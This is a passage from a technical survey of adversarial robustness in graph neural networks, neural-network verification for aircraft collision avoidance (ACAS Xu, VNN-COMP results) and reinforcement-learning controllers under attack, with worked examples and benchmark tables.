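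That finding depends on how many changes the attacker is allowed, though. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five per node, which is few for a node with a hundred links. Nettack's original budget grew with the number of links, and with that budget it fooled the model on 95% of nodes that had at least a hundred. Well-connected nodes would therefore be much less of an obstacle to a fraudster who can make a hundred small payments as easily as five.

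The table shows how the rankings change between graphs. It gives the percentage of target nodes misclassified after one changed link, without retraining. In Squirrel, nodes are Wikipedia pages, and links often join pages of different classes. The GNNGuard defence gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes.

| Attack | GCN, Cora | GCN, PubMed | GCN, Squirrel | GNNGuard, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
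| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| PGD (relaxed links) | 29.3 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 6.8 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| FGA (single gradient) | 27.9 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 8.4 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 6.3 |

Nettack was the best attack overall on the citation graphs when the budget was larger than one link, but it was the second worst on the Wikipedia graphs. Testing only with Nettack would make the GCN on Squirrel look almost immune, just as testing only with ZOO would for XGBoost.

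The simple baseline picks links using the nodes' features and numbers of links, without gradients or a model. It was the weakest attack on ordinary models for citation graphs. Against defended models on the same graphs, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 settings without retraining, probably because the defences had removed most of the elaborate attacks' advantage. The last column shows this, with differences smaller than the variation between runs.

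Ngo and colleagues ranked GNNGuard the best defence on citation graphs, but they deliberately left out attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence, so their ranking applies to attackers who don't know which defence they face. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already weakened GNNGuard considerably with such adaptive attacks. On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia graph, GNNGuard removed every link, and no attack changed any of its decisions. Changing links can't affect a model that doesn't use them, but there is then little point in using a graph model.

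Scale remains a problem too. On a graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the limit of 120 hours.

### When a new link changes the right answer

All these scores assume that the correct class stays the same after the attack. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on artificial graphs, for which they could calculate the most likely class of every node. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, split evenly on average between two classes. The probability of a link is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes, which resembles Cora. A typical node has about four links.

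A link to a node of one class therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2. If a node has three links to class 1 and one to class 2, the odds from its links alone are 4.2³ / 4.2, or about 18 to 1, for class 1. If an attacker adds three links to class 2, the odds become 4.2³ / 4.2⁴, or about 4 to 1 for class 2. A model that still predicts class 1 counts as robust by the usual measure, although class 2 is now more likely.

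Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They compare the model f with a reference classifier g, which always gives the most likely class. When f and g give the same class for the original graph, an altered graph is adversarial if only f's class changes, and an over-robust example if only g's class changes.

The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker links them to nodes of the other class. This percentage depends on the attacker's budget and on how much the features reveal about the class.

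| Links added | Features say little | Features help somewhat | Features almost suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 1.7 |
| Two more than the node has | 100 | 99.4 | 9.1 |

The last row is Nettack's budget. In the first column, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness when Gosch and colleagues used a weak attack, and 11.4% when they used Nettack. Adding a step that spreads the known labels along the links reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without harming accuracy. In the extreme case, a network ignores links and is perfectly robust to changes in them. On these graphs, the best possible classifier that ignores links is right 59.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for one that uses them.

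The reference classifier isn't known for real graphs, so this part of the argument is a conjecture. On a citation graph, Gosch and colleagues found that half of the papers with only one link kept their predicted topic after more than ten link changes, which looks suspicious but isn't proof. They also found that the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the evaluation allowed for changed labels. The objection therefore weakens absolute robustness figures more than comparisons between models.

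The correct answer also depends on why the links changed, so the same added links can call for different answers, as with the loan applicant who either hides a debt or repays it. The reference classifier gives the most likely class assuming the links arose naturally. But if a fraudster pays honest accounts to look respectable, the fraudster's account is still fraudulent, and a model that keeps flagging it is right. If a criminal takes over an honest account and starts paying accomplices, the correct answer has changed, and a model that still labels the account honest is dangerous.

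### Citation graphs and little else

Graph models are used far beyond citation data, and Bahi covers twelve fields, including traffic, power systems, drug discovery and fraud detection. But the attacks and defences above come almost entirely from node classification on a few graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that most defences were developed on only two citation graphs, and they ask whether robustness is even worse elsewhere. In citation graphs, the model predicts a scientific paper's topic, and hardly anyone stands to gain from making that prediction wrong. Ngo and colleagues added the Wikipedia graphs and a larger citation graph, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues added two graphs of Amazon products.

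None of these experiments attacks a model of a power grid, a road network or a molecule. Such studies may exist under the names of their applications, but the standard benchmarks don't cover these applications. Among the attacks these papers cite, the closest to a high-stakes use is a 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues on a graph of financial transactions with 2.5 million nodes. According to Geisler and colleagues, it removed only one link. Work on other tasks includes *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), which uses poisoning to attack models that predict missing links.

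The results would be hard to carry over to physical systems even if the models were the same, because changing a link means something different there. In a power grid, the nodes are substations and other connection points, and the links are transmission lines. An attacker can't add a line by editing data. If a real line fails, the power takes other routes and the correct output changes, so a model that gave the same answer as before would be wrong. False sensor readings are a more realistic threat, but they change node features, which most graph defences ignore. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined seven defences and found that only one of the papers proposing them discussed feature changes.

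A carbon atom normally forms four bonds, so an attack that adds a fifth produces an impossible molecule. An attack that moves a bond produces a different molecule, which may really be toxic even if the original was not. An attacker might report false speeds to a model that estimates travel times, but could hardly add a road. A robustness score from Cora doesn't account for such limits, because the attacker there may add or remove any link.

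## Control-style models on a single decision

Control-style models have so few inputs that verification can often cover a whole region of the input space, whereas a proof of robustness for a graph model rarely covers more than a few changed links.

### Forty-five networks for one system

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses a precomputed lookup table with a score for every possible piece of advice in every encounter. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace this table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) explains that the raw tables for this family of systems need hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight computer has 512 MB of memory.

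Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time left before the aircraft come close (nine values). *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives the size of each network as six layers of 50 neurons. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 take up about 2.3 MB at four bytes per parameter.

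### When the advice should change

Local robustness is the image definition applied to a single state x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, advice(x′) = advice(x).

A safety property covers a region R that engineers choose, and rules out certain outputs there:

for every x in R, advice(x) is not in the forbidden set.

Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other on parallel paths, close enough that one has to turn. The better advice is to turn right if the intruder is half a degree to the left of the nose, and to turn left if it is half a degree to the right. Local robustness around the first state with a budget of one degree would require the network to advise a right turn in the second state too, across the intruder's path. A network that passed this test would therefore give the wrong advice in the second state. Gosch and colleagues' over-robust graph models have the same fault.

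Local robustness is a sensible requirement far from any switching point, but an evaluator has to know where those points are. A safety property avoids this problem because it doesn't assume the network's output at x is correct. For example, it can forbid "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is close and on a collision course, but allow either left or right.

Local robustness is a safety property whose region is a small box around x and whose forbidden set contains every output except the current one. A tool that checks safety properties can therefore also check local robustness.

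### Bounding an output by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In this example, a positive y means "turn", and the safety property requires a turn everywhere in this region.

Interval propagation pushes the range of each input through the network, one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. This is below zero, so the property remains unproved.

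The bound is too pessimistic because interval propagation treats the two hidden units as independent. It combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1, and x₁ can't be both. Halving the region limits how far apart the two values of x₁ can be.

| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
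| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 2.6 |

The output y stays above zero in both halves, which proves the property for the whole region. The true minimum is 0.6, and further cuts would bring the bound closer to it. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.6, no number of cuts would produce a proof, because the input (1, 0) would give y = −0.1, a counterexample.

A second method splits on the hidden units instead of the inputs. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ needs no split. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ + 0.6. Otherwise h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.6. Both formulas are linear and have a minimum of 0.6, so two cases give the exact answer. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

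### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this second method practical for the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets some hidden units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs fail, so many units are never split.

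Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around certain inputs. The checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

Their ten safety properties are still used as a benchmark, and some networks violate some of them. The clearest account of these violations comes from a later competition that used the same networks.

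### What the 2026 competition tested

Much of the work on the robustness of control-style models is called verification, and its main public test is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, up from 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues). The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

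The table sorts the benchmarks by the type of input the network takes. The sorting is approximate because the only published information on a few benchmarks is a name and some technical data. The last column gives the number of instances that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did not solve.

| Input | Benchmarks | Instances | Unsolved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, or a few numbers that generate an image | 13 | 1,213 | 207 |
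| State of an aircraft, vehicle or other controlled system | 7 | 488 | 0 |
| Power loads or readings from machine sensors | 2 | 131 | 1 |
| Numbers from databases and video streaming | 1 | 194 | 0 |
| Sentences, converted to 30 numbers each | 1 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Artificial problems for testing the tools | 3 | 192 | 1 |
| Mixed or other | 3 | 320 | 0 |

The winner left 209 instances (5.8%) unsolved, and all but two of them involve images. Other tools solved some of these, so fewer than 209 were left unsolved by every tool. The contrast between images and control is also partly due to selection, because the designers of several image benchmarks removed the easy instances beforehand.

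No benchmark is described as using a graph model or a row of mixed features, such as a loan application. The competition therefore provides no evidence on graphs or tables, although one competing tool can handle graph networks.

### Results on aircraft, power flow and controllers

The next table gives the winner's verdicts on the seven control benchmarks and on power flow.

| Benchmark | Instances | Property holds | Property violated | Unsolved | Tools that solved all |
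|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original properties | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu, "monotonic" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Stability of a quadrotor | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Power flow | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

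The original ACAS Xu benchmark is essentially solved. Problems that could take days in 2017 now have a time limit of 116 seconds, and the best tools typically need only a few seconds.

The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The 47 violations are less alarming than they look because, judging by the order of the instances, 39 of them concern only the second property. Another six come from three networks that each violate both the third and fourth properties. The first property holds for all 45 networks.

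This benchmark also provides a direct comparison of attacks and verification. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, found 38 of the 47 violations. The standard attack therefore missed nine, even though the networks have only five inputs.

Splitting accounts for many of the proofs. After its attack, SuperSimple computes bounds tighter than plain intervals but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an unfinished tool, proved 85 by using plain intervals and splitting the inputs, as in the example with two hidden units. A late bug spoiled Agate's counterexamples, so it finished last overall. The winner combines splitting with the tighter kind of bound.

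In the power-flow benchmark, a network receives the demand for power at each point of a grid and predicts how to run the generators. A second component calculates how badly the prediction violates physical rules, such as power balance at each point or the limit on what a line can carry. The property requires that no demand near a known, feasible one leads to a violation above a set tolerance. This requirement is better than local robustness because the right generator settings change with demand, and the property allows the network to change them.

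The benchmark's designers chose the tolerances so that a simple version of projected gradient descent would find no counterexample, but six of the 69 properties are false. The networks also contain sines, cosines and products, which many tools handle badly. Two developers built the tool Vibecheck in two months by having the AI model Claude write the code. It solved 66 instances, while the third-best tool solved 48.

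The quadrotor benchmark was also hard for most tools, even though its network has only six inputs. The property concerns whether a controller brings the aircraft back to a stable state. Two tools solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine.

### Why few inputs help

Dividing the range of each of five inputs into ten parts produces 100,000 boxes, and a computer can bound a small network's output on every one. For a digit image with 784 pixels, dividing each pixel's range in two produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers fixed both speeds and the time to the encounter, divided the three remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes and checked each one.

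Tools usually cut inputs only where the bound is still too loose, rather than cutting every input evenly. This saves a lot of work, but the number of boxes still tends to grow quickly with each added input.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and the winner solved all 18 of its instances, some of which let only a single pixel change. The power-flow networks have between 22 and 402 inputs, but each property covers only demands near one starting point. An ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of all possible encounters, which is feasible because there are only five input ranges to split. Even a network with six inputs can be too hard for most tools, though, as the quadrotor example shows.

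### What a proof doesn't cover

A proof about a network applies to the inputs it receives, which may differ from the true state of the world. Suppose an evaluator proves that the network never advises "clear of conflict" for an intruder within 5,000 feet on a collision course. If the distance sensor can be off by 300 feet, an intruder at 4,900 feet may appear to be at 5,200, outside the proved region. The evaluator can allow for this by proving the property for readings up to 5,300 feet and adding similar margins for the other inputs. These margins work for errors with a known limit, but not against an attacker who can send any position.

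The controller benchmarks have a similar gap. The taxiing controller normally takes camera images of the runway as input, but the benchmark replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position and two other numbers. In the quadrotor benchmark, another network approximates how the aircraft moves. A proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that these networks are accurate.

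The specification can also be incomplete. Ten properties cover selected regions, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues note that nobody had used formal verification of this kind to show that a network agrees with the entire table. Their alternative, a Safety Net, runs the network on every grid point in the table and stores the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. For simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu and its vertical counterpart, the networks in the best designs reproduced at least 97% of the table, and a small lookup table corrected the rest.

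A network on its own can give wrong advice for up to 3% of table entries, which is a lot, and checking a handful of safety properties could easily miss these errors. The Safety Net removes them at the grid points, but an actual encounter can fall between grid points. The earlier study with 304,000 boxes covered the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to the encounter. Even a network that fully agrees with the table can give bad advice if the table's assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave are wrong.

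A subtler problem is that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds at every step, so an output very close to a limit can end up on either side of it. In the cruise-control results, for example, the winner proved 34 of the 50 properties, while two other tools reported 17 violations. Those add up to 51 verdicts on 50 properties, so the tools must have contradicted each other at least once. None lost points, because the rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 but don't count it as evidence against another tool's proof.

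Verification tools can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of one image benchmark, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but the organisers can reject a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they found counterexamples.

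One remedy is for the tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Such proofs tend to be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cut their size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, by deleting steps unnecessary to the conclusion. The competition doesn't yet require written proofs, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

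All these proofs concern one decision at a time, so they don't rule out errors that build up over a series of decisions.

The ACAS Xu results do not describe a system in service either. Katz and colleagues call the 45 networks an early prototype. Christensen and colleagues studied proofs of concept, and the horizontal one fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The tables for the full specifications are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed.

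## Control-style models acting over time

A single wrong action by a controller rarely does much damage. If a collision-avoidance network wrongly advises a left turn for one second and the correct right turn from then on, the aircraft ends up nearly where it should be. A wrong action matters because it changes the system's state, which the controller uses to choose its next action, and the error then either shrinks or grows. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

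### Two controllers worked out by hand

Let x be how far some quantity is from its target, for example the temperature of a tank in degrees above the desired value. Without control, x grows by 10% at every step. A controller reads x through a sensor with error d and responds with u = −k(x + d), where k is its gain. The next value is

x_next = 1.1x + u = (1.1 − k)x − kd.

Suppose the sensor error d never exceeds ε in size. With a gain of 0.6, the deviation x follows x_next = 0.5x − 0.6d. With a gain of 0.2, it follows x_next = 0.9x − 0.2d. A test of single decisions would favour the second controller, because a sensor error changes its action by a third as much. But the first controller halves the existing deviation at every step, while the second removes only a tenth of it. The largest deviation D that can persist is therefore 1.2ε for the first controller (from D = 0.5D + 0.6ε) and 2ε for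 the second (from D = 0.9D + 0.2ε).

The table follows both controllers from the target when the sensor always reads too low by ε.

| Step | Deviation with gain 0.6 | Deviation with gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60ε | 0.20ε |
| 5 | 1.16ε | 0.82ε |
| 9 | 1.20ε | 1.23ε |
| 20 | 1.20ε | 1.76ε |
| Limit | 1.20ε | 2.00ε |

The less sensitive controller deviates less for the first eight steps but more from the ninth onward. A controller with a gain of 0 ignores the sensor, so no sensor error can change its action, but the deviation grows without limit. Too high a gain is also harmful. With a gain of 2, the controller overshoots at every step and the deviation can reach 20ε.

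Random testing would rank the two gains in the wrong order here. If the sensor error is +ε or −ε at random, the typical (root-mean-square) deviation is 0.69ε with the higher gain and 0.46ε with the lower one. But if an attacker keeps pushing in the same direction, the lower gain gives the larger deviation.

### Adding an attacker to the decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a control task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R, probabilities p for the next state, and a discount γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a sixth element, B, to this process and calls the result a state-adversarial decision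 process. For each true state s, B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may show the controller instead, usually those within ε of s in every variable.

1. The system is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the controller a state ν(s) from B(s).
3. The controller chooses an action using π and ν(s).
4. The system moves on from the true state s and yields a reward r.

The attacker chooses ν to minimise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so changing an action helps the attacker only to the extent that it lowers this value.

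For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is a Markov decision process with the rewards reversed, so standard reinforcement learning can search for that attacker. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that does best in every state against its own worst attacker, and that a policy that acts partly at random can beat every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the attacker mixes up the observed states so that the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected.

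They also prove that the loss from an attack is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, where α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward. This is the reason for training policies whose actions vary little between nearby states. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the total reward can't fall by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It also can't be used to rank policies, as the controller with a gain of 0.2 illustrates.

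### Attacks on observations

Most experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots earn reward mainly for moving forwards. In the 2020 study, the Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack. An attacker who could change each scaled variable by up to 0.075 reduced the reward to 734, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 2,915.

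A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, as the theory suggests. This attacker needs no gradients from the controller, but it must be able to run the controller many times. Against the Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 state variables, it reduced the reward from 5,687 to −872 with a budget of 0.15 and made the robot walk backwards. The strongest earlier attack had left the robot almost motionless, with a reward of 268.

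Agents that don't use neural networks can also be vulnerable. In the same paper, an agent crosses a small grid using an exact lookup table of the best moves. An attacker who misreports its position by one square can repeatedly send it into a trap. A controller that remembers past observations almost eliminates the problem, because a sequence of readings contains information that a single false reading lacks.

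### Attacks on actions

An attacker, or a worn motor, can also change the action after the controller has chosen it. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a limited change δ to each action. Their strongest attack learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, assuming the interference continues, and then uses projected gradient descent to find the δ with the lowest estimate.

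This attack reduced the Ant's reward from 2,964 to −114, while random changes reduced it to 2,429. The Ant's reward without an attack is about half of that in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study, although both groups trained it with PPO. Raw rewards are therefore hard to compare between papers, even for the same robot.

### Attacks through another agent

Both kinds of attack assume access to the robot's sensors or motors. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls only another body in the same simulated world. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time. A blocker trained against this particular runner wins 86% of the time. It lies on the ground in contorted positions and never stands up, yet the runner falls over.

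To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed value. The runner then beat the attacking blocker 99% of the time but lost to the normal one 78% of the time. The attack evidently works through what the runner observes, not by physically obstructing it. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of games, so random movement isn't enough.

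The attack took 20 million training steps, under 3% of the number used to train the runner. Retraining the runner against the blocker stopped that blocker, but a new round of attack training produced another that beat the retrained runner. The attack is limited by what the blocker's body can physically do, rather than by a perturbation budget. For traffic, this is a more realistic threat model than small changes to sensor values.

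### Pixels or physical states

Many attacks on reinforcement learning alter images, unlike the three attacks above. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) attacked agents that play four Atari games from screen images. Later that year, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) noted that all earlier attacks had used image inputs.

The balance has since shifted, though not completely. Wu and colleagues' survey compares 24 papers on attacks, of which nine use Atari games and five use only Atari. Among the nine papers it discusses under manipulated observations, the category closest to evasion, seven use Atari and four use only Atari. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study tests both image inputs, in four Atari games, and physical quantities, in six MuJoCo robots. In the game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered the score from a perfect 21 to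 the worst possible, −21. Because this attack changes images, it is weak evidence about a controller that reads 11 physical quantities.

### What robust training buys

The 2020 study trained controllers with a penalty on how far the action can change within B(s). The 2021 study used the same penalty, trained the controller and an attacker in turns, and gave the controller a memory of past observations. The table gives average rewards without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack on observations.

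| Robot | Ordinary training | Penalty only | Penalty, trained attacker and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

With the penalty alone, the HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) loses only 17% of its reward under attack, but it earns half the normal reward even without an attack. The combined method loses 22% but earns more reward both with and without an attack. A score based on the percentage lost would therefore favour the worse controller. The differences for the Hopper are less certain because its rewards under attack varied widely from run to run.

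Nie and colleagues defended against attacks on actions by training policies to maximise their estimated reward under the worst interference. Under their strongest attack, this raised the Hopper's reward from 1,473 to 2,575 and the Ant's from −114 to 523, though the Ant still lost more than 80% of its normal reward. With a different learning algorithm, the HalfCheetah's reward under attack rose only from 2,941 to 3,228, compared with 12,088 without an attack.

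*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger recovery on a simulated motorway. The driving policy takes 25 numbers as input. A fast gradient sign attack reduced its reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. The defence cleans each observation in three ways and averages the results, which brought the reward back to 18.38 and the collision rate down to 0.09. But the attack isn't adaptive, because it computes its gradient on the policy without the defence, so the recovery is probably overstated.

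Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness need not reduce performance. They say that a small change to the observed state rarely changes which action is best. If the few states where it does are excluded, the policy that is optimal without such changes is also the optimal robust policy. Ordinary training misses this policy because it reduces the average error in the estimated rewards, while robustness depends on the largest error.

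This is plausible for a game with a few buttons, but the proof assumes a finite list of actions, which doesn't fit continuous control well. In the tank example, the action that returns the temperature to its target in one step is u = −1.1x. This is different for every x, so setting aside every change that alters the best action would leave the attacker with nothing to do. Even with five possible advisories, as in ACAS Xu, the states set aside include those where the correct turn switches from left to right, which are the ones an assessor would want to examine.

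Papers from 2026 have mainly made the tests harder. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks each policy with three families of trained attackers. Because an attacker's strength depends heavily on its training settings, the paper uses many attackers with different settings and reports the lowest reward across the three families. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes the finished policy and trains a new attacker against it, with five random seeds on each of four MuJoCo tasks. This prevents a policy from scoring well merely because it learned to beat the attacker it trained with. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests controllers that learn a model of their surroundings, a type that most earlier work left out.

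### Whether adversarial training harms robots

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) report that *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) found that adversarial training harmed a robot's overall performance more than it helped. They then tried newer training methods on autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. They found progress, but concluded that the methods needed further advances before robots could benefit in practice.

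The simulated robots are an extreme case. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the Hopper's training steps, and its reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. When they attacked every step, it fell to 6, meaning the robot had essentially failed to learn to move. But in their 2021 comparison, a Hopper trained against an attack of the same general type earned 2,755, so the harm depends greatly on how the training is done.

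Later methods avoid most of the performance loss that robust training causes when there is no attack. On all three robots in their main comparison, Nie and colleagues' robust policies earned slightly more reward than ordinary ones when not under attack, though the differences are close to the statistical noise. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, suggests improving the training by using an attacker that learns to strike at a few critical steps. A walking robot is vulnerable only at certain moments, so an attacker that interferes constantly wastes effort when the robot is stable.

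The claim of harm therefore holds for simple adversarial training, but the MuJoCo results are good evidence that the harm isn't inevitable. They are much weaker evidence about physical robots, which also face delays, wear and surfaces that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### Certifying that the whole system stays stable

A guarantee that a prediction won't change can be stricter than necessary. If a car's vision system mistakes a sunny road for a snowy one, the car only slows down, but the opposite mistake can make it skid. In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) therefore certify that the car stays stable even if the prediction changes.

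The network estimates the tyres' cornering stiffness from a camera image. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force the tyres produce for a given slip angle, and it is lower on slippery roads. The method has three stages.

1. Run the network on many copies of the image with random noise added, and take the median estimate.
2. Calculate how far any image change up to a given L2 size could move that median, and widen the range by the network's known error on ordinary images.
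3. Give the range to an adaptive controller, which chooses a speed and settings that keep the car stable for every stiffness within it.

The second stage uses the normal distribution to bound the attacked median. If the noise has standard deviation v and the attack has size ε, this median must lie between the Φ(−ε/v) and Φ(ε/v) quantiles of the unattacked estimates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = v, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. A larger ε widens the range and makes the car drive more slowly. A solution always exists because the car can stop.

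An attack on images from the driving simulator Carla raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200 when the defence was absent. The defence kept instability at 0 under attack and lowered the highest safe speed only from 16.82 to 16.78. A second version, which sorts roads into classes such as "snow" before looking up a range, reduced instability from 200 to 6.36. Yang and colleagues also tested attacks meant to slow the car down, but those results are hard to use because their text describes a fall in average speed from about 28 to 13 on Carla, while their table gives 27.36 under attack.

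The guarantee holds only if the true stiffness lies within the calculated range, which requires a reliable limit on the network's ordinary error. In the version with classes, it also covers only small image changes. With the least noise on Carla, the certified L2 size was 0.61. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over an image of 150,000 numbers shifts each number by less than 0.5 on a 0-to-255 brightness scale.

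The attack is again on images, but the method would work just as well with a range of readings from a pressure gauge. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses false state variables directly and seeks a guaranteed minimum for the total reward.

### Sensors in plants and grids

In a plant or power grid, an attacker often has to deceive a controller and an alarm at once. Wang and colleagues describe attacks through the physical devices and through the network that carries their data. Older industrial devices with weak security make both kinds of attack easier as operators connect them to office networks. The attacker also has to respect physical limits. For example, they must know a tank's maximum level to avoid reporting a higher one. In network traffic, the attacker can freely change the number of acknowledgement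 packets, but changing the protocol or the duration of a connection would make the attack fail.

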